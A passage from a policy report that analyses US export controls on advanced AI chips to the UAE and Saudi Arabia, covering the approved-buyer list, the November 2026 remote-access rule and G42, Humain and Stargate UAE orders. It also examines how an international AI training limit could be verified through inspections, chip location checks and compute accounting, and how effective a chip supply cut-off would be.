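Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days of receiving a request, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS has five more days to tell the applicant. Officials judge each case on American security and foreign policy interests, including the company's ability to comply and its record. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), the official list, had no new names by late August.

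BIS intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers bound for the UAE, but MGX has no exemption, so officials still have to approve them.

### Why BIS gave the UAE this status

BIS justified the change mainly by the UAE's value as a partner. It cited the country's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as well as decades of military cooperation, the UAE's importance as a trading hub and its investment in the United States. It also praised the UAE's own export controls and noted that an American export control officer works there.

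BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), adds that the UAE reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in American data centres, and mentions an end to restrictions on supporting the UAE's drone programmes. So chips were one part of a wider reward for an ally. BIS considered whether the chips might reach the wrong people, but did not discuss in its stated reasons whether an approved company might train a dangerous model.

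BIS could also remove a company from the list as quickly as it introduced the new status. American law exempts such rules from public consultation and from the usual delay before they take effect, so BIS brought this one into force on the day it became available for public inspection.

### A chip order by G42

Suppose G42 orders 50,000 GB300s in January 2027 for Stargate UAE. The chips are above the performance threshold and are going to the UAE, so the exporter needs a licence unless everyone who receives or uses them has approval. G42 and the cluster's operators, OpenAI and Oracle, are all on the approved list, so the exporter can ship without a licence.

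Ownership of the halls could complicate the order. The entries for the American companies cover all their subsidiaries, but G42's entry mentions only one, G42 Cloud Technology. Khazna, which probably owns the halls, is not on the list. If Khazna received the chips on its own account, the exporter would probably need a licence. A licence would probably also be needed if G42 later sold some of the chips to an unlisted Emirati company, because the rule covers transfers within the UAE.

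Customers who rent the chips over a network never receive the hardware, and BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley. G42 could therefore probably rent its chips to a start-up in Cairo or Delhi without permission, although BIS has restricted rentals to Chinese customers since November 2026.

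Approval does not override part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts goods according to their use and user. The exporter still needs a licence if it knows that the chips are for a missile programme that part 744 covers, or for a blacklisted company. It has to check this itself, since no official reviews the order beforehand.

Chips bought without a licence are also not subject to licence conditions. The security and reporting terms of November 2025 presumably still apply to the chips that G42 bought under that licence, but the July rule adds no comparable terms for later purchases. G42 may have made separate commitments before BIS listed it, and the unpublished framework of May 2025 may contain others. Without such commitments, chips that arrived in June 2026 could be subject to stricter security terms than identical chips that arrived in August.

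The order has to arrive before G42's approval runs out on 6 April 2027. BIS explains in its introduction to the rule that G42 and Core42 must become American companies by then or apply again. But the list ends their approval on that date unless BIS gives notice, so G42 might need BIS to act even if it becomes an American company. The deadline falls in the middle of the building programme. If Epoch AI's projection is roughly right, most of the chips for the last 800 MW of Stargate UAE would arrive after it.

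If G42's approval lapsed, it could keep the chips it had, because the rule does not require it to return them. OpenAI or Oracle could buy the rest, since their approvals have no end date.

### An order by an unlisted Emirati firm

A state-owned telecoms company in Abu Dhabi that wanted 1,000 GB300s would not qualify for the exemption for government agencies, which does not cover companies that the government owns. The exporter would have to apply for a licence, or the telecoms company could ask to join the approved list and expect an answer within about five weeks. The company could also rent the same amount of computing power from G42 or Microsoft without applying for anything.

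The exporter would still need a licence if a ministry bought the chips for the telecoms company to install and use. The purchaser does not have to be on the list, but the ultimate consignee and every end user do.

Some of the UAE's AI developers will be hard to classify as either agencies or companies. If the Technology Innovation Institute, which trained Falcon-180B, counts as an agency of the UAE, it can receive any number of chips without a licence or an end date. MBZUAI may count as a grantee, and the rule excludes grantees. BIS does not define "agency" in the rule or explain whether the term includes bodies that belong to a single emirate.

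In November 2026, BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement it had used to control exports of the most powerful chips to unlisted Emirati companies. Its summary of the new rule does not mention the UAE. BIS had deliberately kept controls on those companies four months earlier, so it probably preserved the requirement in another form, but an exporter would need to check the amended regulation.

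### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could legally rent them in another country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this from 19 November. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official vocabulary. It also covers AI systems that do not surpass humans.

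An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The cutoff is a combined TPP score of 12 million, or about 750 H100s according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Dividing 12 million by the H100's score of 15,800 gives about 759.

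According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one system. If a data centre takes on such customers after its chips have arrived, the limit still applies and the owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Operators and exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers.

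The new control is in part 744, so approval under the July rule does not override it. It therefore covers G42, the eight American companies and even data centres belonging to the UAE government. The operators of Stargate UAE would reach the cutoff of about 750 H100-equivalents by renting out only 0.3 per cent of the cluster's first phase.

BIS also began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. It left the Gulf states off this list but can add countries later. It threatened import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export status for countries whose governments tolerate evasion. The UAE could therefore lose some of its new privileges if companies there broke the rule and the authorities did nothing.

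The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to BIS (2026). Inquisitr relays reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted such limits. A Gulf buyer thus depends on the balance between several American departments, and the Commerce Department, which issues its licences, does not always prevail.

### An order by Humain

Saudi Arabia was in D:4 when BIS extended chip licensing to the Gulf, and BIS does not appear to have moved it since. Its designation as a major non-NATO ally in January 2026 did not change its export group. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule restored the licence requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries. An exporter therefore still needs a licence to send advanced chips to Humain, and Saudi Arabia has no approved list for Humain to join.

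The first phase of Humain's October 2026 plan fits easily within the licence of November 2025 if Humain has not already used most of it. The whole plan is for 27,000 chips, which is below the licence's ceiling of 35,000. But the Vera Rubin chips in the second phase are much faster than GB300s, so by Epoch's measure the two phases together equal about 67,000 GB300s, nearly twice the ceiling. If the licence limits computing power rather than the number of chips, Humain will need another licence before the second phase can arrive in the summer of 2027.

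Much of the second phase is for an American customer, but the chips would still need a licence. xAI can receive unlimited chips in the UAE without one, but that approval does not cover the data centre it plans with Humain. The rules are easier for American companies in Malaysia and Brazil. BIS regards both countries as diversion risks but exempts chips for companies headquartered in the US if the exporter reports the shipments.

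Humain must also monitor how much of its cloud Chinese companies rent. The cloud had about 1,200 H100-equivalents in September 2026, so Chinese companies would have had to rent nearly two-thirds of it to reach the new cutoff. Once it has grown to the planned 35 MW, they will reach the same cutoff by renting little more than 1 per cent of its capacity.

Through licensing, the US government can reconsider each stage of the Saudi programme and attach new terms. It has given up most of that control over approved buyers in the UAE, where far more computing power is due to arrive.

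### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress may also gain a larger role in controlling chip exports. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced in the House in December 2025, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can block large arms sales. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are not among those adversaries. The bill would also exempt trusted American companies from some export licensing for other countries, which might help them supply their own data centres in Saudi Arabia.

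Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It was one of three export control measures aimed at China that lawmakers moved to add to the bill. The Chinese government objected, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

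By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate text was still the Armed Services Committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers have to agree on a single text and could drop the act in the process. The act does not appear to have become law by early December.

### What each condition limits

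A restriction regime would need to know what the American conditions actually control. The known ones fall into three groups, and a fourth group is empty:

| What a condition limits | Known conditions |
|---|---|
| Who may hold the chips | Licences for Saudi buyers and unlisted Emirati ones; the approved list and G42's end date; the ceilings of November 2025; licences for buyers with a parent company in China or another D:5 country |
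| Who may use them, and for what | The limit on renting to companies from D:5 countries or Macau; checks on customers; part 744's controls on weapons and military uses |
| How operators guard them | The security and reporting terms of November 2025, which are not public |
| What anyone may train on them | None published |

The UAE's promise of matching investment affects where data centres get built but gives the US government no say over their use, so it fits none of these groups.

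Most of the published detail concerns who may hold the chips. For example, whether a buyer is a government agency or a state-owned company matters a great deal to an exporter, but it would matter much less to an AI restriction regime, because either could train a forbidden model on the same hardware.

### The missing limit on training

Several American rules come close to limiting training. On the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that exporters may need a licence for chips used to train AI models for Chinese companies if they know the models will help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This requirement applies only to particular customers and purposes, so a company could train an extremely powerful general model without falling under it.

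BIS openly intends its November 2026 rule to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented American chips. The rule limits how much hardware they can rent, regardless of how long they use it. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, so a Chinese company could break the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues without reaching the American cutoff. A run of 10^27 FLOP on the same chips would take more than a century. The cutoff would therefore be quite effective in supporting a loose international cap but would hardly help with a strict one, and it would apply only to companies from the listed countries.

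The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights used a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which the first phase of Stargate UAE could reach in about 12 days. But the control would have applied only when someone exported the finished weights, so a company could have trained a model in Abu Dhabi and run it there without triggering the control. Models with published weights were exempt. BIS never enforced this control and has now removed it.

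The unpublished licences of November 2025 seem unlikely to limit training, since the US government wants Gulf companies to build on American technology and its officials have said the terms cover security and reporting. Even if they do, a regime could not rely on a limit that its other members had never seen.

Under current US export rules, OpenAI could train a model with 10^27 FLOP on the first phase of Stargate UAE without asking permission. G42 could do the same if it ran the cluster. But a private Emirati hospital that wanted a few of the same chips to train a program to read medical scans would need a licence or a place on the approved list. A regime that permitted narrow tools and restricted powerful general systems would treat these cases in almost the opposite way.

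BIS could probably write a training limit into the existing system. A limit in part 744 would cover the UAE government and the approved companies as well as Humain. The November 2026 rule offers a model for chips already in place, because it requires a licence when a data centre changes how it uses them. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, so BIS already distinguishes between some kinds of AI. But Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier data centre arrangements contestable, and operators might challenge a broader claim of authority over what they compute.

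Export rules also apply only to chips sent abroad or transferred there, so a limit in part 744 would bind OpenAI in Abu Dhabi but leave it free to carry out the same training run in Texas. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would have little reason to accept that as an international limit unless the United States passed a matching law at home.

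## Checking that the security conditions are kept

American conditions on chips in the Gulf are only useful if someone can find out when a company breaks them. Four things could go wrong at a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

American officials already worry about diversion and about remote access by barred users. A thief could also copy model weights, the files that make up a trained model, and run them on any suitable chips. Forbidden training would involve an authorised user on its own machines, such as an approved company carrying out a larger training run than a restriction regime allowed. No published American rule forbids such a run today.

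| Risk | Evidence that would reveal it | Who can gather it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Machines that do not match sales records; chips that respond from the wrong country | Sellers, operators, BIS officers on visits | Regular full counts; location checks |
| Remote access by barred users | Contracts, payments, ownership records, account activity | Operators, and BIS if it demands their records | Independent audits of customers, including those who rent through resellers |
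| Theft of model weights | Unusual outgoing data; access records; a copy in use elsewhere | The model's developer, the operator, intelligence agencies | A published security standard for Gulf sites |
| Forbidden training | Job records, training code, heavy traffic between chips | Operators and customers | A rule against it, and inspectors with a right to look |

### Counting chips on site

BIS looks for diversion mainly through end-use checks, in which an American official visits the foreign company that received the goods. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure. Specialists pick out risky shipments from trade records, licences and intelligence reports, then notify the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer goes to the shipment's final destination, looks for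 the goods and recommends a rating. The rating is favourable if the officer finds no problems, unfavourable if there are signs of misuse, and "unverified" if the officer cannot complete the check, for example because the company restricts access.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can check unlicensed shipments as well as licensed ones, so it can still inspect the chips that G42 has bought without a licence since July 2026. The exemption rules out checks before BIS grants a licence, but these are rare. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* lists only 54 among the 1,840 end-use checks of the 2025 financial year. The lack of licence conditions on chips bought without a licence matters more, because it leaves a visiting officer with fewer written terms to enforce.

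The audit found that most of the specialists interviewed did not know about or use the main guidelines for choosing targets. One searched the past 12 months of transactions, while another went back five years. The specialists relied heavily on manual searches and spreadsheets to work through millions of shipping records. Officers could not verify 94 of 676 checks, and specialists did not always follow up unfavourable results. The audit covers goods at risk of reaching Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023, so it is not direct evidence about chips in the Gulf, but BIS uses the same kind of check there.

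The number of racks an inspector must check depends on the smallest loss that would matter. Suppose an inspector has the seller's list of the roughly 1,400 racks in the first phase of Stargate UAE, picks some at random and asks to see them. Under a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, a dangerous loss would be about 80,000 H100-equivalents, or 440 racks. If that many were missing, a random sample of ten would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a single missing rack would matter, and the inspector would have to check 1,330 racks for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss.

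Such a visit shows where the machines were on one day, so a regime would need cameras or seals to show that they stayed there between visits. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips once and then use security cameras to make sure none leave. They say such inspections could begin immediately, without new technology, if the host state admitted the inspectors.

### American inspectors in the region

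The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had only 12 export control officers abroad in mid-2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). One of their ten posts was in Dubai and none was in Saudi Arabia. Supporters of a House bill to add more officers pointed out that one officer often covers several countries and that dozens of countries have none, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). Saudi Arabia presumably depended on the officer in Dubai or on visiting agents.

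The officers carried out about 88 per cent of the 1,840 checks in the 2025 financial year. If there were 12 officers all year, each completed about 135 checks, or more than one every two working days. An officer working at that rate has time to visit a warehouse or an office, but hardly enough to take an inventory of a data centre with 100,000 chips.

The numbers have since grown. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He did not say how many were in the Gulf, and the 25 may include staff other than export control officers. He also said that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked to increase the whole enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669.

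That was a budget request, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but critics of BIS also say the agency is under strain. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a letter published later that month that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 per cent of its staff (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth* gives a similar figure for BIS's licensing staff. These losses may not affect inspections, because the enforcement unit has grown from 247 positions in 2024, but licensing engineers help investigators work out what a piece of equipment can do.

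More export control officers would help detect diversion, but their usual job is to confirm that goods are in the right place and properly used. Working out what a cluster is training takes different skills.

### Locating chips from a distance

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let officials check where chips are without sending anyone. According to Legis1, a legislation-tracking site, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification on advanced chips before they are exported, with the first requirements in place within 180 days of enactment.

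One way to verify a chip's location is to measure how quickly it replies to a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after one millisecond has come from at most 100 km away. A chip in Beijing, roughly 6,000 km from Abu Dhabi, would need at least 60 milliseconds to reply to a server in Abu Dhabi. Congestion can make a nearby chip look distant, but a distant chip cannot reply faster than the signal travels. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as it came from the chip being checked.

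The chip signs its answer with a secret digital key to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main security problem, because someone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on such checks.

The method is much better at showing which country a chip is in than which building. If a rack moved from the Abu Dhabi campus to a warehouse 30 km away, the reply time would change by about 0.3 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays could hide. Location checks would therefore help Washington keep chips out of China, but would be less useful to a regime trying to find a small unmonitored cluster in the UAE. They also would not detect a Chinese customer renting the chips remotely.

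The bill may not require such measurements everywhere. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also have allowed periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, or regular certification by an American company that it could account for all the chips, provided it kept continuous and secure control of them. Under that draft, OpenAI or Oracle could perhaps have certified the chips in Stargate UAE. Humain runs its own cloud, so it would have needed audits, location checks or another method that the Commerce Department accepted.

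The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports the bill, argues that location checks would allow more exports because BIS would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and a high risk of smuggling. This argument applies to customers such as the Gulf states. However, the UAE already has much of the access that the checks are supposed to make safe, and the bill would not add location checks to chips that arrived before it took effect.

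The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while Legis1 gives the result as 42–0. In June its supporters tried another route through the House, an amendment by the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga (2026) under which the Commerce Department would begin by assessing possible security mechanisms and reporting to Congress. By mid-July, senators planned to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. The full Senate had not passed the defence bill by mid-October, so the act could not have become law that way by then. Even if it became law at the end of 2026, the 180 days would run until late June 2027, when the first phase of Stargate UAE should already have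 its chips.

### Identifying customers

A barred company can rent chips without moving or altering them, so the evidence is in the operator's records. The operator knows who signed the contract, who pays and which accounts run jobs, but it may not know who ultimately owns the customer or whether the customer is renting the capacity to someone else.

The November 2026 rule on remote access requires operators and exporters to investigate ownership. The operator therefore gathers most of the evidence, although it earns money from the customers it is supposed to turn away. BIS can demand records and punish false ones, but only if it has a reason to suspect a particular data centre. No published rule requires an independent auditor to check a sample of customers.

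G42 has offered to let American officials see more of what happens in its data centres. It planned to build a monitoring system into them, according to a news item that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted without a date. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state, said the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to clusters that G42 uses and owns. This could be very useful, because officials could spot a suspicious customer without waiting for a site visit.

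However, G42 would supply the information about its own conduct. American officials would need some way to confirm that every cluster was connected and that the records were complete. They could compare the system's totals with chip sales and electricity use, or make unannounced visits to a few data halls. Helberg's description also covers only G42's clusters, which would leave out machines that the Emirati government bought for itself.

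### Protecting model weights

Copying a model leaves the original in place, so nobody will notice anything missing. Model files are also small compared with the hardware used to produce them. The largest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its file takes up about 375 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

The company that owns the model is best placed to detect a theft, because it can record who opens the files and watch for unusual amounts of outgoing data. But it may learn of a theft only when a suspiciously similar model appears elsewhere, and by then it cannot recover the copy. Officials therefore have to check the precautions in advance, including staff vetting, encryption and limits on how much data can leave the building.

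Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) warns that protecting model weights may have become harder since July because the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. OpenAI still has strong commercial reasons to guard its models, but it may not have planned for a determined host state that controls the building. BIS could set a minimum standard through its validated end-user programme for data centres, which CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes as voluntary, with strict compliance measures. But G42's present exemption does not depend on joining the programme.

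### Evidence of diversion

The biggest chip-smuggling case American authorities have brought concerns Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that sum would buy 80,000 chips, though the actual number may be lower because the servers' other parts also cost money. If the charges are true, smugglers moved enough hardware to exceed even a cap of 10^27 FLOP within about a year.

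The evidence about the UAE is weaker and mostly indirect. BIS's 2026 budget request lists the country as a transshipment hub (a place goods pass through on their way elsewhere), along with Finland, Malaysia and Singapore. In January 2025 Reuters reported, citing one unnamed source, that organised smuggling of AI chips to China had been tracked out of countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. BIS added two UAE entries to its trade blacklist in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), but a listing does not by itself show that AI chips went missing.

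None of these sources documents AI chips leaving a G42 or Humain data centre for an unauthorised buyer. The most relevant, the Reuters report, concerns trade through the UAE, where a small trading company may pose more of a risk than a well-known data centre campus. The sources do not mention Saudi Arabia.

A clean record at the large sites would not prove much yet, because there have been few chips to divert and inspectors have had little time to notice any diversion. Only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42 before the July 2026 rule, according to Just Security, and Humain had received at least some in December 2025.

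### The dispute over the UAE

Critics of the July rule argue that the UAE does not deserve so much trust. Warren objected that G42 had gained licence-free access despite reported concerns about the diversion of technology to China. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) reports a fear that G42 could lease its new capacity to Beijing, and points out that Chinese technology filled its data centres until about two years ago. Just Security objected that the limits on Chinese remote access had been conditions of the licences, so they lapsed for buyers who no longer needed a licence.

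BIS answered part of that objection in November, when it restricted such rentals through a rule that applies with or without a licence, but the critics' doubts about enforcement remain. Just Security also notes that Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, paid half a billion dollars for a share of a cryptocurrency business that relatives of Trump and of his Middle East envoy had started. The payment gives other governments a reason to doubt inspections that only the Trump administration controls, though it does not show that anyone has ignored a violation.

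On the other side, Core42 holds that the UAE's new status will improve security. Its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some commentary on the rule inaccurate, Combs (2026) reported in July in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. At another event, Al Kaissi stressed the need for a "verified" system of controls that includes cybersecurity, physical security and practical compliance measures, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*. G42 had already told Semafor that it had the protocols to house and own the most advanced chips safely (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025).

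Those assurances come from companies that want to buy chips. A better argument in their favour is that a few large, well-known sites are easy to audit. Inspectors know where the Abu Dhabi campus is, American companies will run the cluster, and sellers have records of what they delivered. The loss of hundreds of racks would be hard to hide even from an occasional visitor. According to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, Emirati officials also accept the security reasons for American controls, although they are frustrated by how Washington applies them.

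That argument is convincing for the bulk diversion of chips, but it does not address the fear that Chinese customers will rent them remotely. An auditor could find every chip in place while a barred customer was using thousands of them from abroad. The defenders would have a stronger case if G42 let outsiders examine its customer records as well as its data halls. They would also have to show that the number of sites will stay small, and the UAE's response to the war makes that doubtful.

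### Dispersed and hardened sites

The UAE is considering dispersing its planned data centres and putting some inside mountains, which would make them safer from Iranian missiles but harder to inspect. If the 100,000 chips of a cluster like the first phase of Stargate UAE were split evenly across 20 sites, each site would have about 12,650 H100-equivalents and could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. Under a strict limit, every site would therefore need continuous monitoring.

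Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, allowing for shifts and leave. Twenty sites would need about 100 people, four times the number of enforcement officials BIS had stationed overseas in July 2026. Cameras and other instruments could replace some of these inspectors, but someone would still have to install, maintain and protect the equipment at every site.

Scher and Thiergart warn against ignoring smaller sites under a looser cap, because improving methods of distributed training could let clusters of around 5,000 chips work together on one large run. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding hidden data centres. That approach would suit a dispersed Emirati programme, since every rack would have a known starting point, but inspectors would still have to confirm where each one ended up.

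Satellites would also be less useful for checking a data centre inside a mountain. They can show the halls and cooling equipment of an ordinary campus, but here they might show only tunnel entrances, power lines and some outside machinery. Military sites would be even harder to check, because the armed forces may refuse visits and may keep their computers off outside networks, which would make remote location checks impossible.

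People who work at such sites may be a better source of evidence. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward and protect people who report export violations to BIS, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country. Many potential witnesses may therefore eventually move abroad, where they could speak more freely. But the bill would not reward someone for reporting a training run that broke no export rule.

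The war could also interrupt inspections. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again in July 2026, after a ceasefire collapsed. Inspectors cannot safely visit a site under attack, and afterwards they would need to confirm which chips the attack had destroyed before removing them from the inventory.

### Checking what the chips compute

A satellite can show that a data centre exists, and an electricity meter can show roughly how heavily it is being used, but neither can prove what it is training. The site's overall power pattern might help distinguish a training run from ordinary customer traffic, but Scher and Thiergart think this method would probably work poorly against a state trying to mislead inspectors. They consider it more feasible if inspectors can temporarily see the code, because the inspectors could then learn what power patterns known jobs produce on that hardware.

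Another approach is to account for the chips' time. The operator records every job, inspectors confirm the records, and both sides work out whether the unexplained time would be enough for a forbidden run. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 hours on a single H100. The first phase of Stargate UAE would supply 182 million H100-equivalent hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6 per cent of them to rule out one such run. To rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP over a year, they would have to account for only a little over two-thirds of the cluster's time.

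Inspectors could check that the records are accurate by repeating part of a declared job and comparing the results. They would need the customer's code and data, which a customer such as OpenAI would not want to give to a rival or a foreign government. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest doing this in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak secrets, but they call that "a tall order".

Physical limits on the machines could reduce the need to see code. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions, because text takes little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. However, Stargate UAE's operators could no longer use the whole cluster for permitted large jobs,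 and inspectors would have to make sure nobody restored the fast links between groups.

A tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip could also save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it works with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready to test and fit to existing chips in less than two years. Installing the devices would still require opening tens of thousands of machines in Abu Dhabi.

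The US government can look for diverted chips using sales records, customs data and occasional visits, and perhaps soon signals from the chips themselves. To find out what a company is training, an inspector needs access to the machines while they are running. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need ongoing physical access to the chips, at least until better devices exist. The host government would have to consent to that access, even at a site that an American company runs.

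## What cutting off chip supplies would and would not achieve

A host government that turned inspectors away would still have to buy its next chips abroad. That dependence is the best reason to think a regime could do without the UAE and Saudi Arabia as members, since supplier states could insist on limits by threatening to stop deliveries. Such pressure has worked before. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and accepted an American auditor because it wanted American chips. But G42 had few advanced chips at the time, and a state with a finished cluster would have less to lose from a cutoff.

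### What stops when supplies stop

The United States could order most of a cut-off by itself. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras are all American, and BIS can control their chips even when a Taiwanese factory makes them. The United States could withhold four things, and withholding each would take effect at a very different speed.

| Supply withheld | Effect on a running cluster | When it bites | How the operator could cope |
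|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | None, but growth stops | Within weeks, once shipments already on their way have arrived | Buy from China, rent or smuggle |
| Technical support | Faults take longer to fix and large training runs crash more often | Days to weeks | Hire engineers, train on fewer chips |
| Software | Installed versions keep working, but updates and security fixes stop | Months to years, or sooner for programs that check a licence online | Open-source tools, unlicensed copies |
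| Spare parts | Broken machines stay broken | Months to years | Stored spares, parts from other racks |

The first damage would come from losing technical support. Engineers from Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle could leave Abu Dhabi within days, and without them a training run on 100,000 chips would probably keep failing. Smaller runs would be less affected, because researchers at MBZUAI already know how to train on about 3,200 chips, although some of those researchers work in California and Paris.

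Installed software would keep running without Nvidia's permission. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch, so the US government probably could not turn them off remotely.

Wear would take much longer to reduce the number of working chips. While training Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 H100s, Meta counted 220 interruptions in 54 days from faulty chips or their memory. If each had permanently disabled a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips in a year at that rate. The true figure is probably lower, since a reset or repair fixes many such faults, but newer chips sit in hotter, denser racks and may fail more often.

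If 9 per cent of chips failed each year, about half would still work after seven years. The first phase of Stargate UAE would take about 12 years to fall below 80,000 H100-equivalents, the number needed to reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP within a year. Even if chips failed twice as fast, it would take nearly six years.

### The UAE frozen at 253,000 H100-equivalents

Suppose the supplier states stop all sales at the end of 2026, just after the first phase opens with its full 253,000 H100-equivalents, while the rest of the world keeps building. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, world compute capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so 2.6 is a reasonable annual growth rate to assume.

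The starting stock is less certain. If the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 grew 2.6-fold in a year, the total would be 52 million at the end of 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) puts the largest data centres at about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27 per cent of all deployed compute. That implies a total of 44 million in July and about 66 million by December. The table starts from 60 million.

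| Years after the cut-off | World stock, H100-equivalents | UAE share if no chips fail | UAE chips still working if 9% fail each year | Chips needed to match them with 2026 algorithms | Time to match a 10^27 FLOP run of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 million | 0.42% | 253,000 | 253,000 | 116 days |
| 1 | 156 million | 0.16% | 230,000 | 690,000 | 42 days |
| 2 | 406 million | 0.06% | 210,000 | 1.9 million | 16 days |
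| 3 | 1.05 billion | 0.02% | 191,000 | 5.1 million | 6 days |

The last two columns assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a trend that Scher and colleagues cite. After three years, the UAE's share of the world's compute would have fallen to about a seventeenth of its starting level. The UAE would have lost a quarter of its chips, but because training would need less compute, the rest could do about 20 times as much training as the whole cluster could at the start. Its training capacity would stay level only if two-thirds of the chips failed every year.

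The world may not keep up this pace. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. The UAE's share would fall less if growth elsewhere slowed, and would hardly fall at all if a regime stopped its members from building. Algorithms might also improve more slowly if the regime restricted research.

Better methods would help the frozen cluster not only train models but also run them. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware presumably explains part of that fall, and a cut-off state could not buy it. Even so, the chips it already had could probably serve many more users each year.

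In an open race, the cut-off would still work well. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the leading training runs would use 125 times as much compute after three years, and a developer that could not add chips would fall far behind. This is roughly how American officials hope to hold back China. But a developer that has fallen behind can still break a fixed limit on training.

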